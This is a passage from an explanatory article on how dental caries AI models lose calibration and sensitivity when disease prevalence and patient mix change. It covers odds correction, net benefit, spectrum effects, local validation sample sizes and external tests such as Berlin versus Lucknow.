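Correcting the odds keeps the probability high when the image shows strong evidence of caries, and mostly changes the doubtful cases in the middle. Dividing every probability by four, because caries is a quarter as common, would give a patient with an unmistakable cavity and an output of 0.99 a probability of about 0.25. The odds correction also reproduces the result for the faint shadow, where halving the prevalence from 20% to 10% of teeth reduced the probability of caries from 43% to 25%.

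The old prevalence in the formula has to be the one the model's probabilities reflect. This is normally the prevalence in the training set, which may differ from the prevalence in the town where the maker collected the images. The probabilities also have to be calibrated before the correction is applied. If only half of the training patients with an output of 0.60 had caries, the correction should start from 0.50, which gives 0.14 instead of 0.20. A clinic can apply the correction itself only if it can see the probabilities. If the software shows only a box around a suspected lesion, the maker has to apply it.

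### The effect of keeping the same threshold

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the patients stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. Sensitivity and specificity don't change either if the clinic keeps the threshold at the same point in that order, but the probability of caries in a patient at the threshold does.

Suppose the software flags patients above 0.50. A patient exactly at that threshold had an even chance of having caries in the training population but, according to the table, has a 14% chance in the clinic. To keep flagging only patients who are more likely than not to have caries, the clinic would need to raise the threshold on the software's own scale to 0.86, where the correction reduces the odds from 6 to 1.

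Whether it should do so depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) explains that any threshold implies how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each necessary one. Someone who treats everybody with a probability above 0.10 accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. At a threshold of 0.50, they accept up to one. The clinic that keeps its old setting now accepts up to six instead of one, although nobody decided to make that change.

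Researchers measure the consequences as net benefit, which is the number of correct flags minus t / (1 − t) times the number of false alarms. The threshold probability t reflects the clinic's priorities. With t at 0.50, one false alarm cancels out one correct flag. Per 1,000 patients, the model's net benefit is then 340 − 60 = 280 at the old prevalence and 85 − 90 = −5 at the new one. The negative figure means that the clinic would do better to flag nobody.

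That conclusion is too negative if a flag only makes the dentist look at the X-ray again. A clinic that would accept nine false alarms for each correct flag should multiply the 90 false alarms by 1/9, which gives a net benefit of 75. So the model can be useful for prompting a second look even if using it to decide when to drill would harm the same patients. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more caries. We can't calculate how many more from Bayes' rule alone, because that depends on how the model's outputs are distributed among patients with caries.

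When disease becomes more common, the model's probabilities are too low. If they were right at a prevalence of 28%, as in English adults in 2009, correcting them for a prevalence of 41%, as in 2023, multiplies the odds by about 1.8. This raises an output of 0.40 to 0.54. Without the correction, the software leaves this patient unflagged even though caries is more likely than not.

### Balanced training sets

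The same formula gives the size of the error caused by a deliberately balanced training set. If half of the training patients have caries, the old prevalence odds are 1. For the clinic with 10% prevalence, the correction divides the odds by 9, and an output of 0.60 becomes 0.14.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this error in models for diagnosing ovarian cancer. They had data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant one. All the women had had surgery, so the team could take each diagnosis from the tissue. They trained logistic regression models, which combine a few weighted measurements into a probability, on the original training set and on three balanced versions of it. They balanced one by discarding benign cases, one by duplicating malignant cases, and one by generating artificial malignant cases with measurements between those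 of real ones.

Balancing the training data did not improve discrimination, as the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, but it made calibration much worse. The team measured calibration by the number that must be added to the log odds to make the predictions right on average. This was close to zero for the models trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those trained on balanced data. The odds formula gives nearly the same figure, since going from a prevalence of 50% to the 19.2% in the original training set changes the log odds by −1.44. When one of the models trained on balanced data gave a 50% probability of cancer, the real probability was about 20%.

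Balancing raises sensitivity at the usual threshold of 0.5, where the uncorrected models found only about 30% of the cancers and the balanced ones about 70%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 gave similar results with the uncorrected models, which still provided accurate probabilities for women and their surgeons. With the balanced models, net benefit became negative at thresholds of 0.3 and above.

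These were small models with three predictors, so the study can't show whether balancing helps a large image model learn. Other evidence is mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* summarizes work by Welvaars and colleagues, who found that resampling could improve the apparent discrimination of some machine-learning models but often made them over-predict. A maker may therefore have a good reason to balance the training set, as long as it converts the probabilities back afterwards. For example, in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained hospital models on five unaffected patients for each affected one and then recalibrated the outputs.

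Image models show the same problem. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau and colleagues (2023) developed models on balanced data for 30 medical classification tasks, 24 of them binary, then applied them to data in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. In a binary task with a ratio of ten to one against the disease, the odds formula turns an output of 0.50 into 0.09. Calibration got worse as the gap between the development and deployment prevalences grew, and thresholds chosen on the development data were no longer the best ones. They propose recalibrating models for the new prevalences, and their experiments suggest that this could lead to better decisions.

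Their recalibration weights each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one. With two classes, this is equivalent to the odds correction. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), an extended analysis of the same 30 tasks, adds that prevalence shift distorts estimates of performance and that an unknown prevalence can be estimated from images without diagnoses.

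The experiments are the clearest evidence that prevalence alone can cause these errors, because the team controlled the proportions of each class. They also test the correction under favourable conditions, because changing the number of diseased images in a collection doesn't change what those images look like. When disease becomes rarer in a real town, it often changes in other ways too.

### When the remaining lesions are earlier ones

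Suppose caries has become rarer because children brush with fluoride toothpaste and dentists catch decay sooner. The 10% of patients who still have caries will then tend to have smaller lesions than the 40% who had it in the training data. Small lesions are harder to see on an X-ray. If sensitivity drops to 0.60 and specificity stays the same, the results for 1,000 patients will be quite different from those the clinic calculated with the formula.

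| Per 1,000 patients, 100 with caries | Lesions as before | Earlier lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Correctly flagged | 85 | 60 |
| Missed | 15 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 |
| PPV | 0.49 | 0.40 |

PPV falls further, from 0.49 to 0.40, but the bigger surprise is that there are 40 misses when the clinic would have expected 15. Dentists are also less likely to notice misses than false alarms. Overall accuracy is still 87%, only one percentage point below the original.

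A clinic can anticipate some of this if the maker reports sensitivity separately for each stage. Suppose the model finds caries in 95% of patients with advanced lesions and in 45% of those with only early ones. If 80% of the diseased patients have advanced lesions, the overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.85. If only 30% do, it is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.60. The whole drop comes from the change in mix, since the model's sensitivity for each stage stays the same. A mix with 70% early lesions is plausible, given that early lesions already outnumber decayed teeth among German 12-year-olds.

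The odds correction can make predictions worse if the remaining lesions are also at an earlier stage. In the shadow example, the correction lowered the probability of caries from 43% to 25%. Suppose that 60% of carious teeth now show only a faint shadow, instead of 30%. Of 100 teeth, 6 carious and 9 healthy ones would have the shadow, so the true probability would be 40%, close to the uncorrected estimate. A clinic that also raised its threshold would miss even more of the early lesions, which would make up most of the remaining caries.

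Usher-Smith and colleagues call this variation between groups of patients the spectrum effect. They explain that it arises because most diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. A test makes most of its mistakes on patients close to the cutoff, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on how many patients are there. In their example, a pregnancy test would do very well in an antenatal clinic, where the women are either clearly pregnant or friends and relatives who are very probably not. It would do worse in the wider community, where some women are only days into a pregnancy.

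They simulated a shift of the whole population towards milder disease, with the dividing line fixed. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by up to about 30%, and likelihood ratios changed tenfold. Specificity rose because healthy patients also moved further from the line. For a dental model, this would mean fewer healthy teeth with doubtful shadows, so the 90 false alarms in the table may be an overestimate.

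Sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence less consistently in actual tests than in the simulation. In a review of 23 meta-analyses that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. In the pooled data, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. At the lower of those rates, specificity in the example would rise from 0.90 to 0.93 as prevalence falls from 40% to 10%. With a sensitivity of 0.60, PPV would then be 0.49, as the simple formula gave, instead of 0.40. The model would still miss the same 40 patients, so an unchanged PPV does not prove that it works as before.

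A maker's choice of test patients can create a spectrum effect even before disease patterns change. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe two evaluations of an imaginary test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The other used the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, a family doctor would calculate a PPV of 78% from the first evaluation and 50% from the second. Even with the right prevalence, the calculated PPV will be wrong if the sensitivity and specificity come from patients who were easier to diagnose. Testing dental software only on deep cavities and perfect teeth would cause the same problem.

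Discrimination can also fall, though a change in prevalence alone would not cause this. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres. The models' AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.95 at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, and between 0.85 and 0.93 at the other centres, where 10% did. Patients who are more alike are harder to rank. In another example, the median AUC of 104 cardiovascular models fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data, and about a third of that fall was due to the outside patients being more alike. A dental model could similarly be worse at ranking a class of schoolchildren with healthy teeth or tiny lesions than at ranking a mixed group of adults.

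### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Researchers have followed several hospital models over years in which disease patterns changed. Those models mostly use patient records rather than images, so the findings are better evidence about calibration in general than about how a dental X-ray model will behave.

The best-known case is the kidney-injury study by Davis and colleagues, which Challen and colleagues used as their example of changing disease patterns. Davis's team trained models on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the incidence of acute kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over that time. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, while discrimination held fairly steady, with a c-statistic of around 0.75.

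Bayes' rule predicts a change in this direction, but a modest one. A fall in prevalence from 7.7% to 6.2% multiplies the odds by 0.79, so a predicted risk of 20% should have been about 16.5%. The difference matters little for a patient far from the alert threshold, but it causes many unnecessary alerts across a national hospital system.

However, prevalence can't be the whole explanation. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven types of model on the veterans' data, for kidney injury and for death within 30 days of admission. All seven types overpredicted more as the event rates declined, but neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees) drifted less than regression models. The odds correction is the same for every model trained at the same prevalence, so a change in prevalence alone gives no obvious reason for some types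 to drift more than others. Among the kidney-injury models, the differences coincided with changes in how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome. By the end, the patients were also older, took more medication and more often had diabetes or a history of cancer.

The errors were larger for EuroSCORE, a formula surgeons use to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues give the results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

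| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average risk according to EuroSCORE | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Predicted deaths per actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so EuroSCORE still distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but its predicted risk percentages had become nearly useless for telling a patient how dangerous the operation was.

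EuroSCORE's average prediction rose while deaths fell, so more than prevalence had changed. In a pure prevalence shift, the average prediction would also have fallen, though not far enough, because fewer patients would have had the features of those who die. Instead, surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, who survived more often than similar patients had before. The researchers suggest that better anaesthesia and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate. Both the patients' features and the risk associated with those features had changed, so the odds correction for a fall from 4.1% to 2.8% would have removed only part of the error. A dental clinic can make the same comparison. If caries has become rarer but the model's average output has risen, the change isn't a pure prevalence shift and the formula doesn't fit it.

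EuroSCORE II, the newer version of the cardiac surgery model, has the same weakness. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) covers 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The model overestimated deaths throughout. In each three-month period, actual deaths were between 50% and 95% of the predicted number, while the c-statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports the opposite error at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level, where 7.9% of 1,486 surgical patients died between January 2019 and February 2026, compared with a predicted 3.1%. The model underestimated deaths there in every full year, with no clear trend. A manufacturer's statement that its model tends to overestimate or underestimate is therefore of little use without the local prevalence.

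A successful prediction model can also change the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors treat the patients a model identifies as high-risk, some of the predicted events will not happen, and the predictions will look too high. In dentistry, this applies most directly to models that predict future caries. If dentists give extra fluoride to every child with a high score and the treatment works, fewer of those children will develop caries than the model predicted. Lowering the probabilities to match would be a mistake if dentists then stopped treating children who need the fluoride.

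Miscalibration doesn't always affect decisions. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, using records of more than 370,000 cases from two German hospitals. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. Neither the AUC nor the net benefit at relevant thresholds changed significantly for any of the three, even during the pandemic. Delirium and sepsis affected only about 1% to 2% of patients, so the tests may have had little power to detect a small loss. Still, the result is a good reason to calculate net benefit at the clinic's own threshold before paying for a correction.

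Prevalence may also be a smaller part of the problem than the arithmetic suggests. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after installation, found that calibration usually deteriorated before discrimination and by more. But the deterioration was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or delayed data, than with changes in the patients or in the outcome's prevalence. These associations don't show that workflow changes caused the deterioration, and a dental X-ray model has fewer data feeds that can fail than a hospital risk model. But if a new sensor or a change in charting causes most of a dental model's errors, correcting its outputs for prevalence won't fix most of them.

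## Test the model on local patients

The calculations in the previous section use a sensitivity and specificity measured on other patients. To measure them in a particular clinic, someone has to run the model on that clinic's X-rays and compare its output with diagnoses dentists made without it. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026) cites an argument by Youssef and colleagues that passing one external test doesn't establish that a model works in general, so each site should repeat the test. Dental researchers have published few such tests. In some, the model lost almost no accuracy, and in one it did little better than chance.

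### Setting up the test

The test should include every patient who had the relevant type of X-ray between two dates, even if the image is poor or the diagnosis is doubtful. A hand-picked set of clear cases makes the model look better than it is, because a busy clinic produces poor images every day. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection*, a 2026 scoping review, found that models did worse on tilted or low-quality images, and that people often had to prepare such images by hand first.

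The clinic can use old X-rays, ideally from before it installed the software, as for the baseline profile. It should record which version of the software it tests and make sure that nobody updates it during the test. Chaple Gil and colleagues likewise call for external validation of locked models.

All of a patient's teeth and images have to be in either the training data or the test, not split between them. This matters most when the maker has already adjusted the model using some of the clinic's images. Two X-rays of the same mouth show the same fillings and the same bone, so a model trained on one has an unfair advantage on the other. In Rahman and Bagci's data, 1,293 of 3,243 patients had teeth in more than one diagnostic category, so a random split of the images would have put many patients in both the training data and the test. They cite a brain-scan study in which splitting by image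 instead of by person changed the measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

For the reference standard, at least two dentists should read each X-ray separately, without seeing the software's output, and settle disagreements by a rule agreed beforehand. They should also read the X-rays the software didn't flag, because those contain the lesions it missed. A dentist's findings on opening a tooth are stronger evidence than an X-ray reading, but they exist only for patients in whom someone already suspected disease.

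The clinic should also fix the threshold in advance, normally at the setting it uses every day. If it tries 20 thresholds and reports the best result, the model will probably do worse on the next 1,000 patients. The clinic should also decide in advance when a box or outline counts as a correct detection. *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues, 2025) used a probability threshold of 0.5 and required the predicted area and the real lesion to overlap by at least 25%.

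A clinic can test either the software alone or dentists who use it, and the results can be quite different. In *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software*, the software alone had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 87% for caries. Interns and specialists who used it reached 99% and 97%, compared with 82% for both without it. Testing the software alone is better for detecting distributional shift, because errors that dentists correct don't appear in the combined results.

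Finally, the clinic should report results by age, dental status and lesion stage, using groups it chose before the test. In the previous section's example, sensitivity was 85% overall, but 95% for advanced lesions and 45% for early ones. Performance can also differ greatly by age. *Machine Learning for Predicting Dental Caries Presence and Severity* used a Brazilian national survey of 23,726 people to predict how much caries each person had had. The model explained 10% of the variation among people aged 15 to 19, but only 3% at age 12 and 2% at ages 35 to 44. It used survey answers instead of X-rays, so this is only indirect evidence for image models.

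### How many patients the test needs

In the clinic where 10% of patients have caries, a test on 1,000 consecutive patients includes about 100 with the disease, and sensitivity depends on those 100 alone. If the model flags 85 of them, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 0.036. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 percentage points, in each direction, so the true sensitivity is probably between 78% and 92%. Specificity depends on the 900 patients without caries, so a measured specificity of 90% has a margin of error of about 2 points.

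To estimate sensitivity within a margin d at 95% confidence, the number of diseased patients needed is 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d², where Se is the expected sensitivity. Dividing that number by the prevalence gives the total number of patients needed.

| Patients with caries | Total patients at 10% prevalence | Margin around a sensitivity of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±7 points |
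| 200 | 2,000 | ±5 points |
| 550 | 5,500 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many patients. If caries becomes half as common, the clinic needs twice as many patients to keep the same margin, so a fall in prevalence gives the clinic a reason to run the test but also makes it harder.

If the model's true local sensitivity is 75% rather than the maker's figure of 85%, a test on 100 diseased patients would fail to detect the difference about one time in four. Agreement with the maker's figure in a test this size is therefore only moderately reassuring.

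The margins are wider within groups. If 70 of the 100 diseased patients have early lesions and the model finds 45% of them, the margin is 12 points. For an age group with 20 diseased patients and a sensitivity of 85%, it is about 16 points. A single practice can use these results to notice a very large failure, such as a model that misses most early lesions, but not to rank age groups. Practices that use the same product and the same type of sensor could pool their patients. Including patients from earlier years also enlarges the sample, but some of them will have the older disease pattern.

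Counting teeth instead of patients solves only part of the problem, because teeth in the same mouth tend to be alike, and so do their results. The usual adjustment divides the number of teeth by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of carious teeth per patient and ρ measures how much more alike results are within a mouth than between mouths. For 400 carious teeth from 100 patients, with an assumed ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1.9, so the teeth provide about as much information as 210 teeth from 210 different people.

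ρ is rarely known in advance. Once the results are in, the clinic can avoid the formula by drawing 100 patients at random from its own 100, allowing repeats, and recalculating sensitivity from all their teeth. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the answers give the confidence interval.

### Berlin and Lucknow

Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis*, ran one of the first tests of this kind in dentistry. They trained a model to outline periapical lesions on panoramic X-rays, using 500 images from the Charité hospital in Berlin. They then tested it on 150 other images from Berlin and 150 from King George's Medical University in Lucknow, India. Four dental specialists marked the lesions on each image, and a fifth reviewed their marks.

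The team scored every pixel separately. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV as 2 × Se × PPV / (Se + PPV).

| Berlin-trained model | Berlin images | Lucknow images |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 22.0% |
| PPV | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Specificity | 99.95% | 99.97% |

The model marked less than half as much of the diseased area in Lucknow as in Berlin, but what it marked was right about as often. These figures are shares of pixels, so the model could have found more than 22% of the lesions but outlined them too small. Specificity is close to 100% in both places because nearly all the pixels in a panoramic X-ray are healthy, so a dentist can learn very little from it here.

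Prevalence can't explain the fall, because both test sets had 100 images with lesions and 50 without. The odds correction from the previous section would therefore not have fixed the model. But the patients and images differed in other ways. In the training images, Berlin patients had about 23 teeth and Lucknow patients about 28. Root-canal fillings appeared in 78% of the Berlin images and 28% of the Lucknow images, and other fillings in 87% and 32%. The hospitals also used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the Lucknow images were brighter and had more contrast.

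Krois and colleagues tested the brightness explanation first. They altered the Berlin training images until their average brightness and contrast were closer to Lucknow's, then trained the model again. The F1 score didn't improve, and sensitivity fell slightly, to 45.7% in Berlin and 19.2% in Lucknow.

Next, they replaced Berlin training images with Lucknow ones in steps, keeping the total number the same. Sensitivity on the Lucknow images rose most steeply as the first 20% were replaced, and kept rising to 40.3% when all the training images were from Lucknow. PPV on the Lucknow images fell from 63% to 54%, so some of the extra marks were wrong. The F1 scores at the two extremes were as follows.

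| | Tested in Berlin | Tested in Lucknow |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Berlin | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| Trained in Lucknow | 50.9% | 46.1% |

The Lucknow-trained model did nearly as well in Berlin as the Berlin-trained one, but the reverse wasn't true. The Lucknow-trained model also did better in Berlin than in Lucknow, which suggests that the Lucknow images were harder. The Berlin-trained model lost 21 points in Lucknow, and training on Lucknow images recovered about 13 of them. The other 8 may be due more to the difficulty of the images than to a mismatch in the training data.

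In the last experiment, the team picked two groups of 30 Lucknow images that all showed lesions. Every image in the first group also showed root-canal fillings and restorations (fillings, crowns or bridges), while the second group's images showed neither. The Berlin-trained model had a sensitivity of 31.7% and an F1 score of 42.7% in the first group, compared with 16.5% and 25.8% in the second.

Krois and colleagues think the model may have relied on the link between lesions and dental work. Dentists put root-canal fillings in infected teeth, which also tend to develop periapical lesions. In Berlin, a model could therefore do fairly well by treating the bright line of a root filling as partial evidence of a lesion. In Lucknow, many lesions were on teeth without that line, so the model would have been less likely to detect them. If this is right, the model fails on the patients who most need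 it, because a dentist may not yet know about a lesion on an untreated tooth.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. Images with dental work could also have shown larger or clearer lesions, and 30 images per group are too few to separate these effects. The team tested only the Berlin-trained model on the two groups. If the Lucknow-trained model had also done much worse on the untreated teeth, that would have suggested their lesions were harder to see. Dental work can't explain the whole gap, because sensitivity on Lucknow images with root fillings and restorations was still well below the 48% in Berlin.

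Matching brightness and contrast doesn't rule out equipment as the cause either, because machines also differ in sharpness and in how they project the jaw. The team had planned for enough images to detect a 5-point difference in F1, so the 21-point drop is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But the study included only two hospitals, so it can't show how large the drop would be at a third.

### Two clinics with the same equipment

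Rahman and Bagci's test had a much better result. They used 5,300 periapical X-rays of single teeth from two clinics in Bangladesh, one in Dhaka and one in Cumilla. Their model sorted the teeth into healthy, carious, crowned and root-filled. Both clinics had the same X-ray unit and sensor, so differences in equipment could hardly have affected the results. The team trained the model on one clinic's images and tested it on all of the other's, then swapped the clinics.

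They compared these results with those of models trained on patients from both clinics and tested on other patients from both, which had an average F1 score of 0.979 over the four categories. The model trained in Dhaka and tested in Cumilla scored 0.974, and the one trained in Cumilla and tested in Dhaka scored 0.968. The average loss from changing clinics was about 0.008, compared with 0.214 between Berlin and Lucknow.

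That average includes three categories that are easier than caries. Crowns and root fillings are bright white on an X-ray, and the models recognized healthy teeth almost perfectly too. Sensitivity for caries (which the paper calls recall) was 0.94 in the combined data, 0.95 when models trained on Dhaka images were tested on Cumilla images, and 0.88 in the reverse direction. The 95% interval for that last figure was plus or minus 0.15, based on three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so sensitivity at a second clinic could depend a good deal on chance in training. Rahman and Bagci attribute the variation to Cumilla's smaller set of 2,200 images.

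The two studies differ in too many ways to show that different machines caused the failure in Lucknow. The Bangladeshi clinics are in one country, and their patients may have had similar teeth and similar treatment. The dataset's compilers had removed blurred images and overlapping teeth, whereas the panoramic X-rays showed whole jaws. Naming a crown is also easier than outlining a faint shadow. Still, the Bangladeshi study shows that a model can move to another clinic without losing much performance, and that an average over several findings can hide a larger loss on the most important one.

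### Extracted teeth, internet photographs and questionnaires

Other dental tests have used different kinds of data, and most found larger losses. *Generalizability of Deep Learning Models for Caries Detection in Near-Infrared Light Transillumination Images* (Holtkamp, Elhennawy and colleagues, 2021) used images from a camera that shines near-infrared light through a tooth, so that caries appears as a shadow. The images showed 226 extracted teeth mounted in a dummy head and 1,319 teeth in 56 patients. Dentists' readings of the images were the reference standard for both sets, because the team didn't cut the extracted teeth open to check for caries.

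The model trained on images from patients had a sensitivity of 0.76 on other patient images but only 0.49 on images of extracted teeth. The model trained on extracted teeth had a sensitivity of 0.66 on extracted teeth and 0.55 on patients, where its positive predictive value was only 0.49. Caries prevalence was similar in the two sets, at 41% of extracted teeth and 49% of patients' teeth. Heat maps showed that when a model missed a lesion, it had relied on a different part of the tooth. False positives in patients often involved fillings that looked like caries.

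The model trained on extracted teeth probably did worse partly because its training set was small. The patients' 1,319 teeth came from only 56 people, and the paper doesn't mention keeping each person's teeth together when dividing them into training and test sets. If the same person's teeth were in both sets, the 0.76 may be too high, which would make the drop to 0.49 look larger than it was.

*Caries Detection and Classification in Photographs Using an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model* (Frenkel et al., 2024) tested a model that is freely available through a website. The researchers collected 718 photographs of teeth from the internet, and five team members agreed on a diagnosis for each before running the model. Accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 97.8% in the developers' own test. This drop is fairly small, given that the developers used standardized, professional photographs and the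 ones from the internet varied in quality.

The results for separate stages were less even. For cavities, sensitivity fell from 87.6% to 71.2%. For lesions without a cavity, it rose from 88.4% to 93.3%, but specificity fell from 91.4% to 82.1%. The model may have classed some cavities as earlier lesions. For the stage in between, where the enamel looks grey or has only a tiny break, sensitivity was 42.9%.

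This collection was also very different from a series of consecutive patients. Three-quarters of the photographs showed caries. With the measured sensitivity of 92.0% and specificity of 91.8%, PPV was about 97% in the collection, but it would be about 55% at a prevalence of 10%. The team also left out teeth with fillings, so a clinic with many treated patients would learn little from the study about how the model handles their teeth.

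The worst result comes from a model that uses no images. In *An Explainable and Transparent Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Dental Caries*, Tirkkonen and colleagues trained it to identify people with caries from their questionnaire answers, using a US health survey of 6,070 people. They then tested it on 3,616 people from two birth cohorts in northern Finland. The AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.550, barely better than chance. Sensitivity fell from 42.0% to 5.3%, while specificity rose from 91.6% to 97.4%.

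Changing the threshold wouldn't help much. At an AUC of 0.55, a threshold low enough to catch most people with caries would also flag most of those without. The model relied most on people's answers about the condition of their teeth and gums, missing teeth, finances, and time since their last dental visit. The link between money and caries may well differ between the two countries. The Finns were all born in either 1966 or 1986, so they were probably more alike than the Americans, which makes ranking them by risk harder. The study can't separate these causes from a possible difference in how examiners recorded caries.

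### Two commercial tools in Los Angeles

The models so far came from researchers, but Farooqi and colleagues tested two products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration in a pilot study in the June 2026 issue of the *Journal of the American Dental Association*. Dentaltown's *JADA Pilot Study Tests Two FDA-Cleared AI Tools for Caries* (2026) summarizes the results. The study used full-mouth X-rays of 90 patients, with an average age of about 61, from the Veterans Affairs health system in Los Angeles. Examiners compared the products' output with records that covered another 6 to 12 months of care, so the reference standard included disease found later.

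| | Caries | Bone loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference standard | 79% and 82% | 78% and 74% |
| Specificity | 80% and 84% | about 94% for both |
| Unflagged cases that were healthy | 97% for both | 81% and 75% |

The last row gives the negative predictive value. The figures for bone loss come from *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation*. Farooqi and colleagues concluded that the tools can reliably rule out disease. For caries, the 97% supports this only if the disease was reasonably common among the cases they counted, because if 5% of the cases were carious, software that never flagged anything would reach 95%. For bone loss, the conclusion looks too strong, because between a fifth and a quarter of the cases the software cleared had the disease.

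The team emphasized specificity and negative predictive value instead of sensitivity, so the results don't show what share of the carious cases the tools found. A clinic needs that figure to tell whether the software misses more disease in its own patients. The specificity for caries means that the tools flagged 16% to 20% of healthy cases. Some of these flags could have been real early lesions that the study counted as false alarms because nobody recorded them within a year.

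### More missed disease, few extra false alarms

In the tests that report both measures, the models mostly lost sensitivity and kept their specificity.

| Study and target | Sensitivity at home | Sensitivity elsewhere | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krois and colleagues, lesion pixels | 48% | 22% | 99.95% to 99.97% |
| Holtkamp and colleagues, patients to extracted teeth | 76% | 49% | 79% to 83% |
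| Holtkamp and colleagues, extracted teeth to patients | 66% | 55% | 64% to 65% |
| Frenkel and colleagues, cavities | 88% | 71% | 98% to 95% |
| Tirkkonen and colleagues, caries from questionnaires | 42% | 5% | 92% to 97% |

A likely reason is that diseased teeth in a new place lack some of the features the model learned to associate with disease. Their predicted probabilities drop below the threshold, while those of healthy teeth stay below it. This doesn't always hold, since Frenkel and colleagues' results for early lesions showed the opposite pattern.

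This kind of failure is harder to notice than the one in the previous section, where falling prevalence made about half the flags wrong. Here the software flags fewer teeth, and most of its flags are still correct. Dentists could easily conclude that their patients are healthier than average. The clinic will reach the same conclusion if it checks only the flagged X-rays, so the panel has to read the unflagged ones too.

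### Few dental models face an outside test

*From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation* suggests that these tests are rare. It searched three databases up to May 2026 for imaging models tested beyond the data used to develop them. Only 15 studies qualified from the 923 records left after removing duplicates. Four of the 15 concerned caries. Many of the rest dealt with tasks such as outlining teeth, counting roots or checking X-ray quality, where a change in disease matters less.

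The true number is higher, since the review includes neither Krois and colleagues nor Holtkamp and colleagues. Both are among the 11 studies in *Explainability, Bias and Generalizability of AI Models in Dentistry* (Mehta, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), a review with a different focus and looser requirements. The two reviews came out within two months of each other and have no studies in common. Nobody seems to have a complete list, but even if both reviews missed several times as many studies as they found, outside tests would still be uncommon.

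Existing tests are often small. In the July review, a model that detects caries on 3D scans of children's mouths did slightly worse on a second group with 119 carious teeth. Schwarzmaier and colleagues tested a photograph model on 143 pictures of front milk teeth. It detected early childhood caries with 97.2% accuracy, but its sensitivity for individual lesion types ranged from 68.8% to 98.5%.

Results for periapical lesions also vary. *Automating Dental Condition Detection on Panoramic Radiographs* reports that its model did surprisingly well on the training dataset and worse on outside images. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence applications in periodontics* describes a similar loss when Hadzic and colleagues tested a model on 3D X-ray scans more typical of a clinic. In a study by Fu and colleagues, which Frenkel's team cites, the AUC on 3D scans fell only from 0.97 to between 0.93 and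 0.96. These studies show no typical loss that a clinic could subtract from a maker's figures instead of running its own test.

### How the reference standard changes the score

A local test and the maker's test may define a correct diagnosis differently, so their results can differ even if neither the patients nor the model has changed. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They X-rayed extracted teeth and scanned them with micro-CT, a detailed 3D X-ray technique that is impractical for patients. An experienced dentist marked early caries on the scans. Other dentists marked it on the ordinary X-rays, either alone or as a group of three who discussed each image until they agreed.

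The researchers trained one model on the group's markings and scored it twice on the same 370 test images.

| Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists' consensus | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
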